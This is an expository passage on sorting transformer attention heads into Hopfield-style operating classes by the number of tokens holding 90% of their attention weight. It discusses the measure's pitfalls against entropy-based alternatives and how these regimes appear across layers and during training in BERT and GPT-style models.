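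D'Amico and Negri saw a similar loss when they iterated on images. They trained a self-attention network on 50,000 handwritten digits, with the value matrices tied to the query-key couplings so that each token had its own energy. When they hid 30% of the pixels, the reconstruction was best after one update, while noisy images took about ten. In both tasks the images then became worse, and the network drifted towards something like the average of all the digits, which appeared to be its end point.

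### Models that repeat their layers

Models can nevertheless learn to work with repeated updates. In *Closing the Loop with Fixed-Point Self-Attention* (2026), the attention part of a layer repeats its update, with the values held constant, until it is close to a fixed point. Each update moves the state only part of the way to its new value, which helps convergence, and the process stops earlier on easy inputs. A fixed point is guaranteed only if the update brings nearby states closer together, and an update can do this without having an energy function.

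Looped language models repeat a whole block of layers. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports that, over 1,000 texts, both the token vectors and the attention weights changed less with each repetition in four Parcae models (140 million to 1.3 billion parameters) and in Huginn (3.5 billion parameters). *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that tokens in Huginn settle after different numbers of repetitions, and that this number is only weakly related to a token's position in the text (a rank correlation of 0.14).

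A sequence can keep drifting even when each step is small, so small changes do not prove convergence. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the differences between successive states of the looped model Ouro became small, but the model did not reach a fixed point.

When looped models do settle, they reach a fixed point of the whole block, including its feed-forward networks, residual connections and many heads. Each head's attention weights become steady because its queries and keys do. This differs from a head retrieving from a fixed set of keys, and it does not support the one-step premise for BERT or GPT-2, which run each layer once.

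### Token clusters over depth

Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet use "metastable" in the other sense applied to transformers, for clusters of tokens that persist across layers. In their theory, token vectors are points on a sphere that attract each other through attention, and the query, key and value matrices are all the identity. Tokens quickly gather into a few clusters, which then merge slowly until all tokens are at the same point. The metastable stage is the long period in which the clusters persist.

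A Hopfield metastable state, by contrast, concerns a single query and does not involve time. A model can therefore have persistent token clusters even if none of its heads is in a Hopfield metastable state.

*Part 1*, the first post in a 2026 LessWrong series on this theory, tested it on BERT-base, two ALBERT models and four sizes of GPT-2. ALBERT uses the same layer weights at every depth, so it comes closest to applying one update repeatedly. The prompts included prose, code and mathematical notation. *Part 1* scaled all token vectors to length 1 and counted the pairs with a dot product above 0.9, a sign that tokens had clustered.

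Clusters appeared in every model and persisted across consecutive layers before reorganising. On long prompts, the share of close pairs reached 0.87 to 0.97 in the smallest GPT-2. With extra repetitions, it came close to 1 in ALBERT-base, but it stayed below about 0.30 in the larger ALBERT even after 48 repetitions.

The energy is a sum of exp(β x_i·x_j) over pairs of tokens. In theory, it should rise at every layer because attraction only brings tokens together. (Hopfield energies have the opposite sign and should fall.) But in every model and on every prompt tested, it dropped by more than 0.1% at one or more layers, so some tokens must have moved apart. The finding is firmest at moderate β, and the post treats the results at large β as provisional until a further run.

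The post's main proposed explanation is the value matrix, because negative eigenvalues can push tokens apart. But the tests compared token vectors before and after whole layers, so the feed-forward networks may also have contributed. The result is evidence against the idea that a trained model steadily increases this particular energy. The tests did not directly measure the Hopfield energy of one head's keys, which is a different function. They showed that clusters and plateaus can appear without the energy behaviour that would explain them in the idealised model, so clusters and plateaus are weak evidence for that mechanism.

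### The classification as a description of weights

The regime labels can be defended without the dynamics, because they come from the attention weights, which describe what the head did on that input. If a query puts 90% of its weight on three tokens, those tokens dominate the average, whether or not a fixed point lies nearby. Comparing heads or layers by the breadth of their attention is also valid without an energy function.

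Some of the mathematics also applies when repeating the update would lead somewhere else. The softmax Jacobian depends only on β and the attention weights from the actual step, so its effect on learning is the same.

On this reading, though, "single-pattern retrieval" means only narrow attention, and "global averaging" means only broad attention. The labels no longer imply that the head corrects errors in its query, that it would return the same answer if repeated, or that the theory's storage capacity applies to it. "Metastable" loses the most meaning, because equal weights on eight keys could come from a tight group of similar keys or from very different keys that happen to have the same score. Only the tight group meets the theory's conditions for a metastable state, and the two cases can look the same from the weights alone.

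A direct test of the stronger meaning would take the keys and queries of a pretrained head on real inputs, run the Hopfield update on the keys until it converges, and compare the final weights with the first ones. If they agreed, the label would correctly describe the fixed point of the memory formed by the keys, even though the head returns values. Neither Sargolzaei's trained models nor Alemanno's simulations include this comparison for BERT, GPT-2 or a vision transformer.

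## Measuring which regime a head is in

Ramsauer and colleagues classified BERT's heads using the attention weights from the ordinary single step, without running the heads to convergence. They counted how many tokens hold 90% of the weight and treated that count as the size of a metastable state. The count is easy to compute for any transformer, but the resulting class depends on several choices that the theory does not determine.

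### From attention weights to a class

The procedure for one head has five steps:

1. For one query, sort the attention weights from largest to smallest.
2. Add them up in that order until the total is at least 0.90. The number of weights in the sum is the state size k.
3. Repeat this for every token in many sequences, which gives a distribution of k.
4. Take the median of the distribution.
5. Compare the median with the number of tokens N and assign one of four operating classes.

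For example, if the weights are 0.05, 0.40, 0.02, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.08, the running totals after sorting are 0.40, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.93, so k = 4.

The table gives the cut-offs for three common input lengths. BERT accepts up to 512 tokens. A vision transformer that splits a 224-pixel square image into 16-pixel patches has 197 tokens, one for each of the 196 patches and a classification token. Ramsauer and colleagues also trained a small BERT on sequences of 128 tokens and divided the 512-token cut-offs by four for that model.

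| Class | Median k | N = 512 | N = 197 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | above N/2 | 257 or more | 99 or more | 65 or more |
| II | above N/8, up to N/2 | 65 to 256 | 25 to 98 | 17 to 64 |
| III | above N/32, up to N/8 | 17 to 64 | 7 to 24 | 5 to 16 |
| IV | up to N/32 | 1 to 16 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 4 |

When attention is spread evenly over N tokens, k is 0.9N rounded up, because 90% of the tokens hold 90% of the weight. For N = 512, k = 461.

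### How three regimes became four classes

The theory's three kinds of fixed point do not correspond one to one with the four classes. Ramsauer and colleagues argue that a global fixed point behaves much like a metastable state of very many patterns, since both converge slowly and average over many patterns. They group single-pattern retrieval with metastable states of a few patterns, because both converge after one update and average over few patterns at most. They therefore treat every head as being in a metastable state of some size, with single-pattern retrieval and the global fixed point as the extremes.

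Class I thus includes both global averaging and very large metastable states, and class IV includes both small metastable states and single-pattern retrieval. At N = 512, a head that spreads its weight evenly over 17 tokens has k = 16 and falls in class IV, although each token gets only about 6% of the weight. Identifying single-pattern retrieval within class IV requires checking the median k itself or the largest weight.

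The theory does not distinguish medium from large metastable states, so classes II and III have no counterparts in it. The cut-offs of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32 are a convention, since they do not appear in the theory's conditions.

### A hard case for the 90% threshold

Suppose that one of 512 tokens has a weight of 0.90 and the other 511 share the rest evenly. The first token reaches the 0.90 threshold alone, so k = 1. If its weight is 0.89 instead, the total is 0.01 short, and each further token adds only about 0.0002. Reaching the threshold then takes 47 more tokens, so k jumps from 1 to 48 and the query moves from the class IV range to the class III range.

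Other measures of spread barely change. The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is often called the effective number of tokens because it equals m when m tokens share the weight evenly. The participation ratio, 1/Σp_i², also equals m in that case but gives large weights more influence. Alemanno uses the participation ratio to count how many stored examples effectively contribute to an output.

| Attention weights, N = 512 | k | Class range | exp(H) | 1/Σp_i² |
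|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 on one token, rest even | 1 | IV | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.89 on one token, rest even | 48 | III | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.85 on one token, rest even | 172 | II | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.80 on one token, rest even | 257 | I | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Even over 17 tokens | 16 | IV | 17 | 17 |
| Even over all 512 tokens | 461 | I | 512 | 512 |

A query with 80% of its weight on one token is therefore in the same class as one that averages over all tokens. By the same measure, a query that spreads its weight evenly over 17 tokens is narrower than one with 89% of its weight on a single token.

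In such cases, k is a poor guide to what the head returns. If the values have similar lengths and unrelated directions, the 511 small contributions largely cancel, and the output is close to 0.89 times one value. Even if all the values pointed the same way, those 511 contributions would make up only 11% of the output.

The jump in k occurs only when the remaining attention is spread over many tokens with similarly small weights. If one of those tokens had a weight of 0.05, k would be 2. But heads with a single dominant token do occur. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token.

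Changing the threshold moves the jump. For the query with an attention weight of 0.89 on one token, a threshold of 0.85 gives k = 1, while a threshold of 0.95 gives k = 280, which is in the range of class I. A query with attention spread evenly over all tokens stays in class I at both thresholds. Researchers can therefore detect unreliable labels by calculating k at several thresholds. The value 0.90 is not special, and *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) uses 0.75 to compare the layers of a language model.

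### Comparing k with other measures

For any set of attention weights, the smooth measures have a fixed order:

1/p_max ≤ 1/Σp_i² ≤ exp(H) ≤ N

where p_max is the largest weight. The three on the left differ in how much they count the tail. The largest weight ignores how the rest is distributed, the participation ratio nearly ignores small weights, and entropy takes more account of them. The state size k has no fixed place in this order, as the table above shows.

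On real attention weights, k and entropy usually agree about which queries are broader. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Radius Attention for Efficient Video Generation*, compared them in transformers that generate video. They wanted to skip low-weight keys to save computation, and so needed to know how many keys each query requires. Finding k means calculating and sorting all the weights, whereas their software obtains the entropy as a by-product of ordinary attention. If the weight were even over exp(H) tokens, the state size would be

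k ≈ 0.90 exp(H)

Chen and colleagues tested this estimate on 44,400 queries. Entropy and k ranked the queries almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.988. But the estimated share of keys was off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and was usually too low. Class IV covers only the lowest 3.1% of the range, so an error of this size can change a head's class. In the hard case, with 0.89 of the attention weight on one token, the formula gives k = 3 rather than 48. Chen and colleagues note that entropy does not determine k.

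The state size gives the number of tokens one must keep to preserve 90% of the weight. Entropy is better for comparing heads whose largest weight is close to the threshold. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* reports a correlation of 0.85, across task categories, between entropy and the share of attention scores a model needed to reach 95% of its full performance.

*Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (Santiago Toledo and Martínez, 2026) compares heads by normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by ln N and ranges from 0 to 1. Its values are easy to misread because the scale is logarithmic. At N = 512, attention spread evenly over 17 tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.45, which looks moderate, although k is in the class IV range. Evenly spread attention has to cover at least 285 tokens to reach class I, and at 285 tokens its normalised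 entropy is about 0.91.

All these measures also depend on which tokens are included. Santiago Toledo and Martínez leave out the classification token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. In language models, the first token often acts as an attention sink and makes heads look narrower. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average entropy in LLaMA-8B of 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it.

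None of these measures accounts for the values, either. A token with a large weight contributes little if its value is short or points away from the head's output. *Contribution Weights* adjusts for this, which lowers the average entropy, excluding the first token, from 2.61 to 2.27. By this measure, the heads draw on fewer tokens than their attention weights suggest.

### Cut-offs that grow with the input

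The cut-offs are fractions of N, so the same k can fall into different classes in short and long inputs. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) gives the number of tokens that hold 90% of the weight for three heads in a Qwen3 language model. The classes in brackets come from applying the cut-offs of Ramsauer and colleagues to these counts.

| Head | 32K tokens | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
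| Layer 2, head 19 | 4,540 (II) | 10,468 (II) | 9,858 (III) |
| Layer 24, head 25 | 13,836 (II) | 24,621 (II) | 39,614 (II) |
| Layer 43, head 31 | 55 (IV) | 21 (IV) | 42 (IV) |

The head in layer 2 uses about as many tokens at 128K as at 64K, but its class changes because the input is twice as long. The head in layer 43 never needs more than 55 tokens and stays in class IV, but all three of its counts would fall in class III if the input were 512 tokens long. At 128K, class IV includes states of up to about 4,000 tokens, which are hardly small.

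An absolute cut-off would have the opposite fault. The head in layer 24 attends to between 30% and 42% of the input at every length, so a limit of 5,000 tokens, for example, would label it narrow at 4K and broad at 32K.

The theory's description of global averaging involves N, but its description of single-pattern retrieval does not. A classification closer to the theory would therefore identify retrieval by the largest weight and global averaging by k/N.

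A causal mask complicates the fractions further, because N differs between queries. If the cut-offs assume N = 512, the tenth token always falls in the class IV range because it has only ten keys.

### What the median hides

A median can describe a head poorly because queries in the same head often behave differently. Chen and colleagues found that k varied by orders of magnitude between queries in the same head. *Tactic* (2025) gives the example of a language model's output "The Answer is ...", where in some heads the token "Answer" attends to far fewer tokens than "is" does.

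Suppose 55% of a head's queries have k = 2 and the other 45% have k = 400. The median is 2, so at N = 512 the head is in class IV. If slightly different texts reversed the proportions, the median would be 400 and the head would be in class I. Neither class describes the head, because its distribution of k has two modes and no typical value between them. Ramsauer and colleagues plot the full distribution of k for every head, which makes such cases visible, but the class label discards this information. Reporting the share of queries in each class would keep most of it.

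The median can also miss a query that is rare but important. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 passages of up to 128 tokens. In most layers, the classification token's attention was about as broad as that of other tokens, but in the last layer its average entropy was 3.89, or about 49 effective tokens. They suggest that the token gathers information from the whole input in that layer, since BERT uses its final vector to judge whether two passages belong together. The token supplies only one query per passage, so it has almost no effect on the median.

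The same objection applies more strongly to medians over larger units. Pooling the k values of all heads in a layer can make a mixture of broad and narrow heads look like a layer of medium ones.

### Baselines for untrained heads and shuffled inputs

To tell whether a class reflects something a head has learned, one needs to know what an untrained head would get. Suppose the scores for one query are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The softmax turns them into lognormal weights, and a formula from Chen and colleagues then gives, for large N,

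k/N ≈ 1 − Φ(s − 1.28)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If s = 0, all weights are equal and k/N is 0.90, as it should be. Queries and keys whose entries are independent with variance 1 have scaled scores with s = 1. The formula then gives k/N = 0.61, or about 313 of 512 tokens, which is class I.

Class I is therefore the default for a head with random scores of ordinary size, so finding a head there is not evidence that training taught it to average. Ramsauer and colleagues found that the heads of their small BERT began training in class I.

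Narrow attention is not proof of learning either. As s increases, random scores pass through all the classes:

| Standard deviation of random scores | Class |
|---|---|
| up to 1.28 | I |
| 1.28 to 2.43 | II |
| 2.43 to 3.14 | III |
| above 3.14 | IV |

The last boundary is only rough at N = 512, because a few extreme scores dominate the sum. Multiplying random query and key matrices by a large number would put a head in class IV, where it would concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens. A fair baseline for a narrow head is therefore an untrained head whose scores have the same spread, rather than one from a freshly initialised model, where scores are usually much smaller.

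Running the trained model on the same tokens in random order and recalculating k tests whether a head's regime depends on word order. Shuffling the attention weights instead would not test this, because k depends only on the sorted weights and would not change. If k stays the same on shuffled text, the head's breadth does not depend on grammar or on the meaning of the sentence as a whole, though it could still depend on position or on individual words. A change in k is harder to interpret in later layers, because shuffling alters the vectors they receive from earlier layers.

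Clark and colleagues used a comparable control when they tested how well BERT's attention reflects grammar. They trained a small classifier to find the word each word grammatically depends on from attention weights and separate word vectors. It was right 77% of the time with the trained model's attention, but only 30% when they replaced most of BERT's weights with random ones. The difference shows that training put grammatical information into the attention patterns, which a count of tokens could not have shown.

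### Regime and function

A head that always puts its full weight on the previous token has k = 1 for almost every query, so in Hopfield terms it retrieves a single pattern. But it can do this by comparing the position information in the query and the keys, whatever the words are. It then finds the token by its address, as ordinary computer memory does, rather than by its content.

BERT has such heads, at least approximately. Clark and colleagues found four heads that on average put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that did the same for the next token. Other heads find words by their grammatical role. One head in layer 8 finds the verb that a direct object belongs to with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. But for nouns that modify another noun, the best head is right 70.4% of the time and the fixed-distance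 rule 70.2%, so that head may have learned little more than to attend to the next word. The state size cannot distinguish these cases, because a head can concentrate on one word in all of them.

Researchers can also measure where a head attends. Santiago Toledo and Martínez use the mean attention distance, which is the average distance between each image patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. Two heads with the same low entropy can differ greatly on this measure, because one may attend to a neighbouring patch and the other to a distant one. For text, *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) records the average weight on the first token and on tokens at distances of 0 to 3. These measures are particularly useful for narrow heads in GPT-style models, because such heads tend to focus on predictable positions, including attention sinks and tokens at a constant distance, according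 to *CRISP* (2026).

The word "retrieval" is also confusing because *Full Attention Strikes Back* defines a retrieval head by function, as one that can recall information from far back in the text. All three heads in the table above qualify, but one of them needs 24,621 tokens to cover 90% of its weight at 64K, which is far from single-pattern retrieval.

A narrow head can also return something other than what it matched. *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model* (Burns, 2024) distinguishes auto-association, in which a memory returns the pattern that the cue resembles, from hetero-association, in which it returns a different pattern linked to the one the cue resembles. Because keys and values come from separate matrices, an attention head can do either or a mixture of both with the same attention weights. Alemanno separates condensation, in which one stored example has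 nearly all the weight, from memorisation, in which the output is a copy of a stored example. The two coincide in the simplest version of Alemanno's model but need not on structured data such as images.

Finally, a head's function can switch on and off while its attention remains narrow. In the layer 8 head that links direct objects to verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator token. Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to the separator is a way of doing nothing when the head's function does not apply. As evidence, they found that from layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to separators had very little effect on BERT's predictions. A query that attends to its verb and one that attends to the separator can both have a small k, so the head may be in class IV throughout, although it performs its grammatical function for only some words.

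## Regimes across layers and during training in BERT

Ramsauer and colleagues introduced the four operating classes in 2020 to describe pretrained BERT models from the Hugging Face library. Their main example is bert-base-cased, the version of BERT-base that distinguishes uppercase from lowercase letters.

### The layer profile of BERT-base

The table shows the class that Ramsauer and colleagues describe as typical of each group of layers, and the range of median k that defines that class for 512 tokens.

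| Layers | Typical class | Median k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | 257 or more |
| 3 to 5 | II | 65 to 256 |
| 6 to 8 | IV | 1 to 16 |
| 10 to 12 | III | 17 to 64 |

Attention is broadest in the first layer, narrowest in the middle, and of medium breadth at the end. The boundaries are loose, because heads in the same layer can belong to different classes and the middle layers contain many heads of both class II and class IV. The paper's figure gives the median for every head, but the text doesn't give totals per class. The appendix has plots for other pretrained BERT models, and the abstract summarises the pattern as averaging in the first layers and metastable states in higher layers.

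A year earlier, Clark and colleagues had measured the entropy of BERT-base's attention. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, had very broad attention, typically putting at most 10% of it on any one word. Clark and colleagues describe the output of such a head as roughly a bag of vectors, meaning an average that keeps little trace of which word contributed what.

This agrees with the class I finding, but the 10% figure constrains k only weakly. Nine tokens with 10% each reach the 0.90 threshold, so such a head could have a k as low as 9, which would put it in class III for the 128-token passages that Clark and colleagues used. Not all the early heads are broad, either. One head in layer 1 and two in layer 2 put more than half of their attention on the next token.

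*How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) grouped the 384 heads of BERT-large by how far away they attend. About 26% of the heads, mainly in the first layers, attended mostly to distant tokens and gave little weight to special tokens such as the separator. A head that averages over a whole passage would put much of its weight on distant tokens, but so would a head that concentrates on one distant word, so attention distance alone doesn't show how broadly a head attends. More than 95% of the heads stayed in the same group when the analysis used only a limited amount of data, which gives some support to labelling a whole head, at least for attention distance.

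Heads with ordinary random scores fall into class I by default, so the first layer's heads may be in that class because they changed little during training.

### Separator tokens and narrow heads

The layers with many class IV heads, 6 to 8, are among those where over half of BERT's attention goes to the separator token. Each passage in Clark and colleagues' experiments had two separators among about 128 tokens, so uniform attention would give them about 1/64 of the weight. Some class IV heads may therefore be narrow because they attend to separators rather than because they retrieve a particular word.

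Attention to separators does not always make k small, however, because of the 90% threshold. If the two separators together receive 60% of a query's weight and the other 126 tokens share the rest evenly, k = 97, which is in the class I range.

Two findings favour the view that a BERT head attends to separators when it has nothing to contribute. The first is that small changes in attention to separators barely affect BERT's predictions. The second is that the separators' own queries put more than 90% of their attention on the two separators. Clark and colleagues considered whether a separator might instead collect information about its whole segment for other tokens to read, but then its queries should attend broadly over the segment.

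Ramsauer and colleagues count separators like any other token when they calculate k. Recalculating k without separators, with the remaining weights rescaled to sum to one, would show how many heads are in class IV only because of separators. The remaining weights could be very small before rescaling, so one would also need to report how much attention the separators received.

### Training a small BERT from scratch

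Ramsauer and colleagues trained a small BERT and recorded k during training to find out when the classes form. They used the BERT-small configuration published with the language model ELECTRA. It has 12 layers of 4 heads, token vectors with 256 entries, and inputs of 128 tokens. They trained it on English Wikipedia and BookCorpus. A run of 1.45 million steps took about four days on a single GPU.

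For roughly the first 9,000 steps, the heads stayed in class I. Between steps 9,000 and 10,000, the loss dropped sharply for the second time and many heads in the middle layers moved to class IV. Other heads moved to class II. Most of them then barely changed during the rest of training, which was more than 99% of the total. Most heads in the first layers continued to average.

Heads in the last layers also left class I around the time of the drop, but they continued to change and moved towards class III. Ramsauer and colleagues plot two example heads, one from layer 6 whose distribution of k settled after the drop and one from layer 12 whose distribution kept shifting.

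The loss and the attention changed at the same time, so the timing does not show which caused the other. Narrower attention could have improved the predictions, or the token vectors could have become more informative first, which would improve predictions and also make the keys easier to tell apart.

Training can also change a head's regime through layer normalisation, which rescales each token vector between the parts of a transformer. Its learned gain lengthens or shortens the vectors. Longer vectors produce longer queries and keys, which has the same effect on the attention weights as a larger β. Ramsauer and colleagues argue that this helps heads leave global averaging, where gradients are small. When they switched layer normalisation off, they could not keep training stable. But the gain acts on the input to all the heads in a layer, so it cannot by itself explain why heads in the same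 layer end up in different classes.

### What the Jacobian measurement adds

A head that stops changing may have found a useful pattern, or its gradients may be too small to move it away from a poor one. Ramsauer and colleagues ask whether the switch to class IV is functionally important or an artefact. To examine how well the heads could still learn, they measured the Jacobian, which determines how strongly the training signal reaches the query and key matrices. They report that gradients were largest in classes II and III, evenly distributed in class I, and close to zero in class IV, which explains why the class IV heads settled so early.

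A class IV head does not necessarily have a small gradient. With 128 tokens, class IV includes every median k from 1 to 4, so it contains both the most sensitive heads, which split their weight between two tokens, and the least sensitive, which put it all on one. Elsewhere in the paper, Ramsauer and colleagues write that small metastable states have the largest gradient. This conflicts with their summary for class IV unless most of the class IV heads in BERT-small were close to single-pattern retrieval, as their near-zero gradients suggest.

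Besides the Jacobian, the gradient depends on how much the loss would change if the attention weights changed, which is very little for separators in most of BERT-base's layers. A head that has concentrated its attention on a separator can therefore lose its training signal both because its weights no longer respond to its scores and because the loss barely responds to the weight on the separator.

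### Do class III heads collect task information?

Ramsauer and colleagues suggest that the class III heads in the last layers gather the information needed for the task, and that efforts to improve BERT should focus on them. Their reasons are that these heads kept learning after the main drop in the loss, and that replacing attention with a plain average raised the error on masked words far more in the last layers than in the first or middle ones.

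Some other results point the same way. *How Far Does BERT Look At* found that some heads in the highest layers of BERT-large changed with the task, and proposed that higher layers hold more task-specific knowledge while lower layers handle general features of language. The classification token's broad attention in BERT-base's last layer also looks like information gathering. But this token hardly affects a head's median, and an even spread over its 49 or so effective tokens would give a k of about 45, which is in the class II range for 128-token passages.

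These results don't isolate the contribution of class III heads. The averaging test changed all the heads in a layer at once, so it compared layers, and the last layers differ from the others in more than the class of their heads. They are closest to the output, and no later attention layer can make up for what they lose. A better test would compare heads of different classes within the same layer. The hypothesis also covers whatever task the model is trained on, but the test measured only masked-word prediction. Training the model on several tasks and removing individual heads would show whether class III heads matter more for some tasks than for others.

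A head can also have a medium k simply because it attends to punctuation. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the deep layers of BERT-base often attend to full stops and commas. If these make up a tenth of a 512-token passage, a head that spreads its weight evenly over them has k = 46, well inside class III. Such a head might be summarising clauses or sentences, or it might be using punctuation as other heads appear to use separators. Checking which tokens receive 90% of the attention weight would distinguish such heads from those that draw on content words.

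### Whether the drop in loss depends on the heads

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) later tested more directly whether specialised heads are responsible for a drop in the loss. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, they trained BERT-base with three random seeds and measured how often a word's most-attended word was the one it grammatically depends on, rather than measuring k. This match rate rose abruptly at the start of a steep fall in the loss, between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test in which a model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one, jumped shortly afterwards.

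Heads do not specialise at a fixed step. BERT-small had processed about 150 million tokens by step 9,000, while BERT-base, with larger batches and longer inputs, had processed about 2.6 billion by step 20,000.

Chen and colleagues then added a loss term that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps.

| Attention between related words | Masked-word loss | BLiMP accuracy |
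|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

Suppressing this attention throughout training made grammatical accuracy worse, so the grammatical heads were useful. This is much stronger evidence than the coincidence in timing that Ramsauer and colleagues observed. But promoting this attention did not improve accuracy and made the loss considerably worse. The penalty did not target how broadly heads attended, so a model trained with it could still have narrow heads that attended to separators or unrelated words.

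The suppressed model's loss still fell sharply at around 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model learning a different strategy that competes with grammatical attention. A large drop in loss can therefore occur without the heads that would normally seem to explain it, which is a reason to be cautious in explaining the drop in BERT-small.

In a simpler setting, attention patterns were the obstacle to learning. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained a single-layer transformer with eight heads to apply a linear map. When the loss for one row of the map dropped to zero, the entropy of two heads fell over the same period, and those heads had learned the pattern for that row. In a setting where the model had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, adding a bias towards the correct attention pattern let it finish learning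 in under 1,000 steps and removed the abrupt drop in loss.

### Why heads can switch abruptly

Heads can switch regimes suddenly without a sudden change in the training conditions. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analysed a simplified attention layer that must pick out one informative token from a sequence of random ones. Each head has a single trainable vector, which acts as a fixed query. If that vector is close to zero, all scores are nearly equal and the head averages over the whole sequence, as heads in class I do.

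Let m be the alignment of a head with the hidden feature that marks the informative token. Near the averaging state, m grows exponentially with training time τ:

m(τ) = m(0) exp(Cτ)

Here C measures how steeply the loss curves downwards in the direction of the feature. The time needed to reach a noticeable alignment ε is therefore

τ = (1/C) ln(ε / |m(0)|)

Growth from 0.001 to 0.01 takes as long as growth from 0.01 to 0.1. The head improves throughout the plateau, but the attention weights stay almost even and the loss hardly moves until near the end. This may explain the long class I phase in BERT-small, although a full transformer has many interacting layers and the formula does not predict at which step its heads will switch.

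There can be several switches when a model has several features to learn. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained models on sequences in which the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions, some more informative than others. At first, all heads concentrated on the most informative group. Later, different heads specialised in different groups, in stages.

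The number of stages completed depended on the size of the training set, and the amount of data matters in BERT too. Catteau and colleagues trained a BERT with 4 layers of 8 heads on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. When the set was large enough, the best head's attention abruptly came to match grammar as the error dropped. Models trained on small sets overfitted early and never made this switch. The four most common grammatical relations all emerged at about the same training set size.

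In the simplified layer, heads can also come to differ from one another by fitting noise in a small dataset, without finding any of the real features. A change in attention patterns therefore doesn't prove useful specialisation. Researchers who record only k during training could mistake fitted noise for specialisation, so they should also measure performance on new data.

### Whether heads stay in their regime

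Studies of larger language models also place most of the narrowing early in training. *$S^3$* (2026) tracked the average attention entropy of Pythia-1.4B, a GPT-style model with public training checkpoints, on ten fixed texts. All of the decrease occurred in about the first 2% of the training steps. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports that specialised heads emerge rapidly and relatively early in pretraining. It uses grammatical attention and induction heads as markers. An induction head locates an earlier occurrence of the current word sequence and helps the model copy what followed.

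The differences between layers also appear early. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) measured attention entropy throughout a 5,035-step training run on 20 billion tokens. Entropy fell in all layers at first, while the ranking of the layers by entropy remained largely the same. Heads in the deep layers quickly became different from one another. Those in layer 1 did not, and their normalised entropy stayed close to 1, the value for evenly spread attention. This matches the persistent averaging in BERT's first layers, although the study measured entropy and did not sort heads into the four classes.

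Individual heads can change even when their average stays steady. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traced selected heads back through earlier checkpoints and measured their attention to the second mention of a word. In a model with 160 million parameters, one head gave that mention less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. The share then fell to 69% at step 5,000 and ended at 93%. In a model with 410 million parameters, the selected head reached 72% at step 3,000 but ended training at 34%. Because the heads were selected using the finished models, they are weak evidence of how common such switches are. But they show that a head can concentrate on a token early in training and later shift much of that attention to other tokens, unlike the middle-layer heads of BERT-small.

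## Regimes across layers in GPT-style models

No study found sorts the heads of GPT-2, Llama or a later GPT-style model into the four operating classes. Burns proposed a similar classification for transformer heads, based on the median number of tokens that hold 90% of the attention weight. A small median would mean "point-like" attraction and a large one "metastable-like" attraction, though Burns warns that input tokens are not memories in the usual sense. The evidence on GPT-style models comes from related measurements, such as entropy, the attention weight on the first token, and token counts that engineers collect to speed up attention.

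The classes are harder to apply to GPT-style models than to BERT because the causal mask gives every query a different number of keys, and because many heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is.

### The number of keys grows with position

The token at position t can attend to t keys. If a head spreads its weight evenly over all of them, its state size k is 0.9t, rounded up. The table shows how such a head is classified on a 512-token text if one applies the cut-offs for N = 512 to every query.

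| Positions | Number of queries | k | Class range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | 17 | 1 to 16 | IV |
| 18 to 71 | 54 | 17 to 64 | III |
| 72 to 284 | 213 | 65 to 256 | II |
| 285 to 512 | 228 | 257 to 461 | I |

The median k is about 231, so a head that averages as broadly as it can ends up in class II.

A simple correction is to divide k by t for each query and take the median of the ratios. The cut-offs become 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32. The head in the table has a ratio of at least 0.9 at every position, which puts it in class I. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) makes the equivalent correction for entropy, dividing it by the logarithm of the number of visible positions. However, it first averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer, so its scores cannot classify single heads. Several narrow heads that attend to different tokens would look like one broad head.

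The ratio does not work for short prefixes. It cannot be smaller than 1/t, so a query at position 10 with all its weight on one key has a ratio of 0.1 and falls in the class III range. Leaving out the first 31 queries solves this for k = 1. Another option is to use only the last query of many texts of equal length, which keeps N constant but gives just one query per text.

The ratio also changes for heads with a fixed reach. A head that attends evenly to the last 64 tokens has k = 58 once that many tokens are available. Its ratio is in the class I range up to position 115 and reaches the class IV range at position 1,856, although the head's behavior doesn't change. For such heads, k is more informative than the ratio.

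### Why heads attend to the first token

Attention weights must sum to one, so even when no key is useful for a query, the head has to put its weight somewhere, ideally where it has little effect on the output. Under a causal mask, the first token is the only one that every query can reach. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* that this token's value vector has a length close to zero in models with standard attention.

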